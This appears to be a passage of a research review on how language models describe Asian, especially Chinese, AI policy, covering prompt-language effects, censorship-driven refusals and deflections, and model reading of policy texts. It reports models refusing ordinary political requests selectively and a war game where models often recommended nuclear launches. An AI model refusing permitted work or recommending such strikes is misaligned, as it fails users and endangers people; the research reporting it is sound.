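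Kim and Kim also asked 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name and dialling code. When asked in Japanese, the American model Llama 3 gave the Japanese answer 46 per cent of the time and the American answer 21 per cent. It seems to have used the language as a clue to which country the user meant. In that case, answers in two languages can differ and both be correct. If an analyst asks whether companies must label AI-generated images and doesn't name a country, a model might reasonably describe Korean law in Korean and Japanese law in Japanese.

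### A study that found little effect of language

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two statements giving the viewpoints of two different countries. The models had to pick one viewpoint, call both equally correct or call both wrong. They reported that the models' choices in Russian, French and Chinese differed only marginally from those in English.

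For some models, the differences between languages look more than marginal on the 14 events involving the United States and China. GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese viewpoint 21 per cent of the time in English and 43 per cent in Chinese. Qwen2.5, however, chose the American viewpoint 29 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in Chinese. Such changes partly cancel out across models, and with only 14 events, changing the answer on three of them can move a score by 21 points.

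The design probably explains much of the rest. The prompt already contained both countries' arguments, so the models had less need to draw on what they had learned in each language. Google Translate had produced the foreign versions from English, so the Chinese text presenting China's viewpoint was a translation of an English account of it. The models could also avoid taking sides, an option Guey and colleagues did not offer. And Chinese state media don't have much to say about many of the events, such as a border dispute between Britain and the United States in 1859.

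Nobody has tested these explanations separately. If the supplied text is the main reason, an analyst who gives a chatbot the documents should see less difference between languages than one who relies on the chatbot's memory.

### Do opinions tuned in English carry over?

The language used in post-training could matter, as well as the language of the training corpus. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models gave answers stable enough to analyse, and these showed few differences between languages. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

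The researchers then tuned two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to express more left-wing or more right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. The views the models expressed shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. A company that tunes its chatbot in English may therefore also be changing the opinions it expresses in German. The study included no Asian languages, so it doesn't show whether the same would happen in Chinese or Japanese.

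*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, in English and Chinese. Its title attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, but its results on language are less clear. Before post-training, all seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, mostly by small amounts. After post-training, five of the seven were, which could easily be chance. These results suggest that at least part of the language effect comes from the training corpus, and that post-training can strengthen, weaken or hide it.

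### AI regulation in 16 languages

One audit, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), included AI regulation among the 14 topics on which it tested 11 models in 16 languages. On each topic, a model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. A program learned to tell the model's favourable texts from its critical ones, then measured where the neutral texts fell between them.

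The neutral texts on AI regulation varied in position about three times as much between languages as between models. An analyst may therefore change an answer's slant more by switching from English to another language than by switching chatbots. No language's texts leaned the same way on every topic.

Differences in wording between prompts in the same language accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, and language for about 7 per cent. An analyst should therefore rephrase the English question a few times and see how much the answer changes before concluding that asking in Chinese changed it.

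Amayuelas and colleagues used a single set of translations, made by Claude Opus 4.7, so they can't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's word choices. Their measure also compares a model only with itself, so a text could fall exactly halfway between the model's two extremes and still misreport what a government has said.

The evidence on AI risk itself comes from prompts in English. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 models to a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. Kauk used one English prompt and suggests varying the language in later work.

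### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

When someone asks a question in Japanese, the model may also reason in Japanese before it answers. Most audits can't show whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning changes the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separated the two with a fictional war game.

The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. After nine rounds of rising tension, it recommends the final move, which can be a nuclear launch. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. In the version where the country is already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

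Touchent then told the model which language to think and write its analysis in, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model recommended a launch.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

When the question was in English, the launch rate was 93 per cent with an instruction to reason in English and 37 per cent with an instruction to reason in Japanese. A bad translation of the question can't explain this difference, because the English text was the same in both cases. Changing the question to Japanese while keeping the reasoning in English lowered the rate from 93 to 80 per cent, which could be chance. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect, since the launch rate for the English question had been 40 per cent without it.

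It is less certain that the reasoning caused the change. The required reply put the chosen move before the written reasoning, so unless the model changed the order, it wrote its Japanese analysis too late to affect the choice. The effect would then have come from hidden thinking or from the instruction itself.

This four-way test used only Claude Sonnet. In the main experiment, five of the nine models (GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) showed no language effect. Most of these five recommended a launch almost every time in every language, so they showed little restraint that asking in Japanese could increase.

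Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the atomic bombings, makes the models more cautious, but the results in other languages make this less convincing. Claude Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when the country was winning, while Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate was 53 per cent in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

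A war game is very different from a summary of Japanese AI policy, but the experiment suggests that an analyst could try asking in English and telling the chatbot to reason in Japanese. It also shows that ordinary audits may miss differences between languages, because a model asked a question in Japanese may still reason in English, when reasoning in Japanese would have led to a different answer.

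### What a difference between languages proves

Suppose a chatbot describes loss of control as a minor concern in China's AI Safety Governance Framework when asked in English, and as the main concern when asked in Chinese. If both questions named the same version of the document, and the difference persists when they are repeated, at least one answer is not a neutral report. The comparison doesn't show which. In this example both would be wrong, because loss of control is one serious risk among many in the Framework.

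Prompting in the local language also doesn't always make a model's answers more accurate. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two ChatGPT models' simulated attitudes to risk with those of real people in Nanjing and Hong Kong. In every case tested, the models' answers were further from the real ones with Chinese prompts than with English prompts. The study was about risk-taking in general, not AI, but unlike the political audits, it compared the models' answers with those of real people.

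Agreement between languages doesn't prove accuracy either. When Weeber and colleagues tuned models only in English, the models' answers shifted in all five languages.

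## Chinese-built models as guides to Chinese views

An analyst who distrusts Western chatbots on China could ask a Chinese one. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are free or cheap and learned from a great deal of Chinese text, but they have to comply with Chinese law. In the audit of 11 models on disputes between the United States and China, the Chinese-built ones leaned towards Beijing. That alone would do little harm to someone who wants to know Beijing's position, though refusing to answer or leaving out critics' views would do more.

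### What the law asks of a model

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of internet censorship, which the state has long delegated to companies. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release.

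*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, reports that a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of the 2,000 required test questions to pass. A refusal counts as acceptable, and so does an answer within state-approved limits. The model may wrongly refuse at most 5 per cent of the harmless questions, but companies probably write these themselves, so a model that avoids many subjects close to a sensitive one could still pass.

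In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had improved its blocking of political content. In post-training, a developer can tune a model on examples of acceptable answers until it declines sensitive questions or gives approved replies. This tuning is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it too, but they don't get the filters on the company's website.

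In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report with Swedish government funding, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for traces of this tuning in a small Qwen3 model. They began its hidden reasoning with a sentence about remembering what to say about China, then let the model continue. It produced rules such as "Avoid any negative or critical statements." That opening was likely to prompt a list of rules, so the model may have made up the wording. But CEIAS reports that the same method produced "neutral and objective" for the United States, Kenya and Belgium, which suggests that the model treats China differently.

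### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media. Because the subjects were deliberately sensitive, the refusal rates don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary questions about China. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

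| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% |
| American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention her arrest. Some answers disputed the question, and others avoided it, like one that described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". A few were fabricated. For example, one model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

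The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, but this is weak evidence of censorship. When Pan and Xu excluded refusals, answers from ChatGLM and DeepSeek were about as long as GPT-4's or longer. Much of the remaining difference comes from GPT-4o, which wrote roughly twice as much as most of the other models.

A Chinese model might refuse to answer a question because censorship removed the subject from its training text, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes by asking the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the only cause, the refusals should largely disappear in English. Refusals did fall, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

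Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, which the Chinese models refused far less often. This makes it unlikely that the models were just cautious or technically weaker. It does less to rule out gaps in the models' training text, because Pan and Xu had checked that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on these 30 subjects, so the training text probably covered them too.

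The ChatGLM version tested refused least often of the four models, possibly because it was released before the Measures took effect. But this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

The form of the refusals is perhaps better evidence of deliberate tuning. A model that lacks a fact usually gives an answer anyway. In the test of 35,880 governance questions, the Chinese models hardly ever responded that they didn't know, although they were usually wrong. Apologies that appear mainly on forbidden subjects therefore look more like something developers trained into the model than a sign of missing knowledge. Pan and Xu say, however, that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

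None of the 145 questions was about AI policy. The closest were about a CAC regulation on online content, the rules on real-name registration and the social credit system, all of which Pan and Xu put among the 30 less sensitive questions. A question about "big data" surveillance was not among those 30. Across the Chinese models, refusals were rare for questions about leaders and policies and most common for questions about democratic movements.

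### Newer models

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-5.5. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but this difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

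The researchers got clearer results from a second experiment, in which they kept a request the same and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than another country or an invented place. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the campaign was peaceful and supported the government. This pattern suggests that they are fairly unlikely to refuse to summarise a ministry's AI plan.

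In Chinese, the models often deflected a request instead of openly refusing it. A count of refusals would not include these deflections, and an analyst reading the answers through a translation tool might not notice them.

Models also differ in how they treat claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims of this kind, such as the statement that Taiwan is independent in practice. Ten of the models treated the claims much like other political content. Censorship partly explained the low scores of models from two Chinese laboratories.

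### Can developers remove the guidance?

Many foreign companies build products on Chinese open-weight models, so an analyst may be using one without knowing it. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some of these foreign products, and found that no company's models were completely free of what they call information guidance. The term covers refusals, answers that recite an official statement, and answers that look normal but play down criticism or put the government's achievements first. The tests were qualitative and give no overall rates, so this finding could mean anything from occasional slanted answers to constant ones.

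When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released versions altered to stop refusals, but these still gave guided answers. Traces of this guidance also remained in a model that Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built on Qwen2.5 for another purpose. The model's answers about human rights in Xinjiang briefly listed the allegations and added Beijing's denials. One answer described the model as inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

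NurAI, a Malaysian model built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", the reply was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

Abeja wanted a model good at Japanese, and NurAI's makers wanted one that followed Islamic values, so neither had much reason to work on Chinese politics. But Colville and colleagues also tested models whose developers had tried to remove the censorship, and none of the developers had removed the guidance entirely. Colville and colleagues think this is probably because retraining is expensive. A developer with more money and a good knowledge of Chinese politics might do better.

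The amount of guidance also varies between versions of the same model. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 answered. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed almost no guidance, but a later version of R1 showed some of the most. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the usual tuning on example answers, which fits the idea that much of the guidance comes from post-training.

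Without web access, Kimi K2 Thinking followed the official Chinese line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. With web access, on Moonshot's international website, it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. Other answers began with international sources but were replaced partway through by a refusal message, probably because of a filter. The web version would usually be more useful to an analyst, who can at least see that something is missing when an answer disappears.

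### Questions about other countries

The CEIAS experiment tested whether China's rules also affect answers about other countries. In April 2026, the author put the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. The total of 5,760 answers excludes the 160 about Taiwan, which the author analysed separately.

Claude scored each answer from 0 (kept to the country in question) to 3 (barely mentioned that country and repeated Chinese official language). For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to "peaceful development". Claude gave 551 answers a 2 or a 3. If all of these came from the English run, they make up just under one in ten of its answers.

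The models' scores depended far more on the topic than on the country. The models had few problems with food, geography and education, but many with political opposition, human rights and Taiwan policy. The table shows how often they scored 2 or 3 on the ten worst topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
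| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

GLM-5 would seem a good choice to anyone who tested it only in English. Qwen was steady across the ten topics, but on other countries' policies towards Taiwan it had the highest failure rate of the four models, 86 per cent.

The author asked each question once, machine-translated the questions into Mandarin, and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The author also tested no Western model for comparison, although one would be unlikely to repeat Chinese slogans about Australia often.

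AI policy is not among the topics named in the article. Most technological topics received clear answers, but surveillance and the international order, which both come up in AI policy, were among the topics that caused trouble. A question about how Japan regulates AI might get a normal answer, while one about Japan's view of global AI governance could get a paragraph about China. The test did not include China as a subject, so its results are a stronger warning against using these models as guides to Japanese or South Korean views than as guides to Beijing's own.

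*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found a much milder preference. In March 2025, DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and a GPT-4o model rated six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated President Macron of France above Xi, and it gave its highest ratings for countries and regions to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

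The contrast with the CEIAS results may come from the format, since a number from 1 to 5 leaves little room for an official statement. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to justify its rating of Xi, it wrote, "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". An analyst would normally ask for prose, so the CEIAS results are probably the better guide.

### Where a Chinese model may do better

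Models built in China may know Chinese documents better than Western models do. Three of them did best at naming articles of Chinese statutes, and Chinese-built models improved most when questions were asked in Chinese. But they had no clear advantage over Western models on governance statistics.

Other countries have also invested in national models, hoping they will understand local matters better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from school, civil service and citizenship exams. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first on the Chinese questions, with 85.3 per cent against 81.7 for GPT-4o. The scores are consistent with a set of 109 questions, in which case Qwen2 would have answered four more correctly than GPT-4o. The questions came from C-Eval, a benchmark Alibaba had already used to evaluate Qwen2,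 which may have helped the model.

None of the other national models beat GPT-4o on questions about the country or region they were built for. South Korea's HyperClovaX scored 71.7 per cent on the Korean questions, while GPT-4o scored 87.6. The Thai model was almost 27 points behind GPT-4o, and a Swedish model built for the Nordic languages did much worse than GPT-4o on Norway. All these models are now old, and some are far smaller than GPT-4o. But the results show that a developer's nationality does not guarantee local knowledge, so a Korean model may not be the best source on the AI Basic Act.

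Chinese models have another advantage on this subject because AI safety is not taboo in China, as Xi's speech and Framework 2.0 show. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found in 2024 that leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. The limit on wrongful refusals also gives companies some reason to let their models answer harmless questions.

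A model that works from the Chinese text of Framework 2.0 could pick up something the English version omits. The Chinese text says that illegal content from AI could threaten social stability, public safety and "ideological security", but Colville and colleagues noticed that the English version leaves out "ideological security". An analyst who asks about the English text alone would miss this open statement of the Party's concern. A Western chatbot could also find it if it reads the Chinese version.

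Nobody seems to have tested whether Chinese models describe Chinese AI policy accurately, so what follows is a judgement. A Chinese model has little reason to refuse to discuss any of the eight positions in the source key, including the scientists' warnings about human survival, because none attacks the government and their authors stated them all openly.

A Chinese model is most likely to fall short in describing the regulator's 31 risks. It could list them correctly, with core socialist values first, without explaining that this first item means censorship, and measuring precision and coverage would not reveal the omission. It would also probably leave out critics such as Lao Dongyan. An analyst could use a Chinese model to find documents and explain terms, then look elsewhere for criticism.

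### Western models also refuse

Switching to a Western model does not avoid political refusals altogether. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures, using six languages, and found some refusals or omissions in models from all three groups.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on what users may post, describes the largest recent test. In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). All the prompts were in English and came from an address in Australia, where none of these laws applies.

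Two of the seven prompts asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or institution. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests for the restrictive places and 14 per cent for the freer ones. A limerick without any criticism counted as a refusal. The automatic labels matched human reviewers' judgements 97 per cent of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be a scoring error.

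Models differed widely around this average. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* names Claude, Llama and DeepSeek among the models responsible for the gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet refused all five flyers against Xi and wrote all five against President Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five against Xi but wrote every flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, so its refusals did not simply depend on how strict a country's laws are.

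The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The models may have learned caution from their training text, or their developers may have tuned them to avoid helping users take legal risks. When asked for an opinion, models often cited such risks when they advised against joining protests in restrictive countries. On these opinion questions, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

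A request for a protest flyer is also very different from a request to explain a law, so the results do not show that Claude or Llama would refuse to describe China's AI rules. An analyst would probably not run into this problem often, but it could arise if they asked a model to set out the case against a Chinese policy, for example to prepare for a debate.

A model's explanation for a refusal is not evidence either. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Trump or King Charles. One refusal from Llama included the claim that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. An analyst would need to check that claim against Chinese law before reporting it as fact.

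## AI policy documents read and compared by models

An analyst can avoid relying on a model's memory of a document by pasting the original into the chatbot. The model still has to pick out what matters, judge how strong the wording is and compare the document with others. If the analyst asks the chatbot to search instead, the model also has to find the original.

### Ten AI safety documents compared in Japanese

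The Japan AI Safety Institute ran the test closest to the analyst's task. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tried to automate the "crosswalk", a side-by-side comparison of two documents under the same headings. The headings were the 15 categories in the institute's map of AI safety work, such as red-teaming, data quality, transparency and international cooperation.

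The ten documents, none of them from China, were the British AI Security Institute's research agenda, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, South Korea's AI Basic Act, a Japanese status report, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, an OECD report, a French strategic review and a Canadian research programme's annual review.

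The procedure had four steps:

1. ChatGPT-5.2 read each document and extracted its "activities", each with a named actor, a defined action and a supporting quotation.
2. It assigned every activity to exactly one of the 15 categories. For example, the British institute's hiring of technical experts went under education and human capital.
3. Five open-weight models received these lists. For each category, they summarised the British agenda and one of the other nine documents, then described the differences.
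4. Each model scored how similar the two documents were in that category, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document had no activity in the category, the score was 0.

With nine pairs, 15 categories and five models, this produced 675 scores. The instructions, the categories and the models' answers were all in Japanese.

The scores depended heavily on the model, although all five worked from the same lists and instructions. Qwen3 Next and Gemma 3 disagreed comparatively often, and Nemotron Nano 3 tended to differ from the rest. The other two models were Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b. On average, the models found the British agenda most similar to the other documents in the categories of safety research and international cooperation. They found it least similar in the category of watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, but they disagreed widely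 about that category.

### How close the models came to the experts

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs, the British agenda with each of the two American documents. The models' scores differed from the researchers' scores by 1 to 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement among the three researchers as high.

The experts' scores for international cooperation show what these averages mean.

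| British agenda compared with | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

If a model gives the second pair a 3, its score differs from the experts' scores by 1, 2 and 1 points, or 1.33 on average. A score of 4, the median, would differ by 0, 1 and 2 points, or 1 on average. No score could have a lower average difference, because one expert saw limited overlap where another saw nearly identical content.

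Part of the gap between models and experts comes from the experts' own disagreements. Across 30 comparisons (two pairs of experts in each of 15 categories), the two experts differed by an average of 0.8 points, calculated from their published scores. A model 1 point away from the experts was almost as close to them as they were to each other, but a model 2 points away was not.

Based on the same published scores, a program that ignored the documents and answered "2" every time would have differed from the experts by 1.1 points on average, near the better end of the models' range. The similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to how much two documents have in common, though the summaries behind them may still be useful. Semitsu and colleagues think the lack of examples and detailed scoring rules in the instructions probably contributed to the gap between the models and the experts. They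 recommend using the method to draft comparisons that people then check.

### What the experiment did not test

Semitsu and colleagues did not test the first two steps, extraction and sorting. The experts worked from the same extracted lists as the models, along with model-written summaries, so they were unlikely to notice if ChatGPT had missed an important paragraph. The table shows that, on international cooperation, the experts placed the British agenda much closer to the 2025 plan than to the 2023 order. This may be a fair reading of the documents, or it may depend on which passages ChatGPT extracted.

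Models are also most likely to miss relevant material during extraction. If a model reads China's AI Safety Governance Framework and overlooks the short passage on loss of control, its comparison can mislead the analyst even if it compares the remaining passages perfectly.

The experiment provides little evidence on how well models read Asian policy, because people checked only British and American documents. It used a draft English translation of the Korean act, and the act has changed since. The researchers also did not repeat the procedure in another language to see whether the Japanese instructions affected the scores.

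The 15 categories are too broad for a question about loss of control, which would probably fall under "addressing societal risks", together with weapons, critical infrastructure and the job market. Two documents could score highly there because both discuss power grids, even if only one mentions AI escaping human control. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a document that never mentions a subject gets the same score as one with completely different content. A source key with narrower positions would avoid both problems.

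### Claims checked against a text

The American research organisation RAND built a test of how well language models check a single claim against a report, which should be easier than comparing two whole documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The models had to give each claim one of six grades of truthfulness, rather than mark it true or false. The finer scale was meant to show how they handle unsupported statements, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

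The systems chose the right grade between 48 and 54 per cent of the time, well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from random guessing among six grades. Some of the errors may have been close to the right grade, so the results don't imply that half the statements in a chatbot's summary are false. The results were preliminary and came from basic versions of the systems, which RAND thinks may need changes before they can support high-stakes policy work. RAND's researchers also tried using AI to write the test claims, but had to correct its output substantially.

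These results also matter for measuring precision, because a model judge does much the same job as RAND's systems. Someone scoring a chatbot on Chinese AI policy should therefore have a Chinese reader check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. The models did poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning, but improved when given selected evidence. Giving models good evidence seems to help more than letting them search for it, at least for claims about American politics in English.

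*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 Chinese and 500 English policy texts collected from government websites. A language model wrote three types of question about the texts: what a clause meant, how to solve a practical problem, and whether something complied with the policy. A model judge then marked the answers of 11 models right or wrong against reference answers.

| Model | Chinese policies | English policies |
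|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 68% | 68% |
| o3 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 48% |

The 11 models tested are all now old. Eight did better on the English policies than on the Chinese ones, but the two sets contain different policies, so the Chinese questions may have been harder.

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the reference answer in meaning. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest resemblance of the 11 models, 0.71, but the lowest accuracy, 40 per cent across both languages. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, 77 per cent, with a resemblance of 0.65. Small models could score well on resemblance by repeating clauses from the policy without answering the question. Such answers could easily mislead an analyst, because their official wording makes them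 look faithful.

Models given the text also fabricated details. In one example, a policy mentioned "compliance requirements" without explaining them, and two small models invented a requirement about data privacy. The same could happen with a vague phrase in an AI law, such as "significant impact" in South Korea's.

After further training on 2,500 of the benchmark's questions, a small Qwen3 model's score on the rest rose from about 53 to about 95 per cent. Some of this gain may come from learning the style of the reference answers, since the training and test questions came from the same source. But researchers who used a model to label Chinese policy documents also found that training on good examples made a large difference.

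### Chinese policy documents by the million

Researchers had more success with Chinese government documents when they gave the model a narrow task and checked its work against that of experts. For *CAPC-CG*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules that China's central authorities issued between 1949 and March 2023. They split the documents into 3.3 million paragraphs and had a model label each paragraph's instructions to local officials.

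The five main labels were for paragraphs that prohibit something, authorise it, press officials to achieve it, encourage officials to carry it out flexibly, or are deliberately ambiguous. Analysts of AI policy need the same distinctions, since a chatbot that turns "encourage" into "require" misstates the policy.

Three specialists who read Chinese spent three months learning to apply these labels. They worked from a written codebook, labelled about 500 paragraphs a week separately, then discussed their disagreements and tightened the rules. Sun and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

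kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 91 per cent of paragraphs and would agree on 43 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.43) ÷ (1 − 0.43), or 0.84. Even the specialists, who knew Chinese policy well, started at 0.67 and needed training to reach 0.86.

They then labelled 6,000 paragraphs to train and validate the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and prepared another 1,900 for a final test. The model first classified each paragraph as containing a positive instruction, a prohibition or neither.

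| Preparation of the model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 79.3% | 0.62 |
| Instructions and three examples | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| Training on the experts' labels | 91.0% | 0.84 |

In a second stage, the trained model sorted the positive instructions into the four remaining labels with an accuracy of 87.5 per cent and a kappa of 0.83. A positive instruction gets the right label only if both stages classify it correctly, so about 80 per cent would be labelled correctly if the errors were independent. The model agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, although the two kappas come from slightly different formulas.

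The model's remaining errors would matter in an account of AI rules. It sometimes labeled a passage as a prohibition when the passage permitted the state to punish companies. It also confused passages that encourage flexibility with ones that are deliberately vague. Of the three first-stage labels, prohibitions were the hardest for the model to identify, perhaps because they are rare.

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, studied an even larger collection, with 3.3 million whole documents from central, provincial and city governments between 2000 and 2022. Language models identified the industrial policies among them and extracted each one's target industry, policy tools and tone (supportive or restrictive). Fang and colleagues refined the prompts, extracted the information in several stages and verified the results. They found that after 2013 the central government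 took more control of industrial policy and local governments followed it more closely.

Both projects used fixed categories and checked the output, whereas a chatbot user normally asks an open question and accepts the reply. They also studied patterns across huge numbers of documents, where random mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out, which doesn't happen when an analyst reads a single framework. Both collections end before China issued its AI Safety Governance Framework, and neither project asked a model to describe a government's position on AI risk. Still, the projects show that models can read official Chinese fairly well once experts have specified what to look for.

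### Can a search find the original?

Often the analyst doesn't have the document and relies on the chatbot to find it. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find documents separately from how well they understand them. They used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents for 830 difficult English research questions into 11 other languages, keeping all the evidence for each question in one language. The models either searched a fixed collection for the documents or received them directly.

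The table shows how often one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered correctly.

| Language of the documents | Model had to search | Model received the documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| Chinese | 15.7% | 91.4% |
| Korean | 10.1% | 85.5% |
| Japanese | 4.3% | 73.9% |

When given the documents, the model did almost as well in Chinese as in English. When it had to search, it answered far fewer questions about the Chinese documents, so most of the loss came from difficulty finding the evidence. In Japanese, the model had difficulty both finding the evidence and answering questions when given the documents.

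Each row is based on about 70 different questions, and the Japanese search score reflects only three correct answers. Translated documents may also differ from ones that Chinese or Japanese authors wrote. But the score of the strongest system tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also fell, from 64.7 per cent with the original English documents to 42.3 per cent when the evidence for each question was in one of the 12 languages.

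*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with live Google searches, suggests different reasons why searches fail. It contains 200 puzzles that each require clues from at least two languages. In one, the solver must identify a town from a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. Ten current models solved between 33.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 69.7 per cent (Claude Opus 4.8) of the puzzles.

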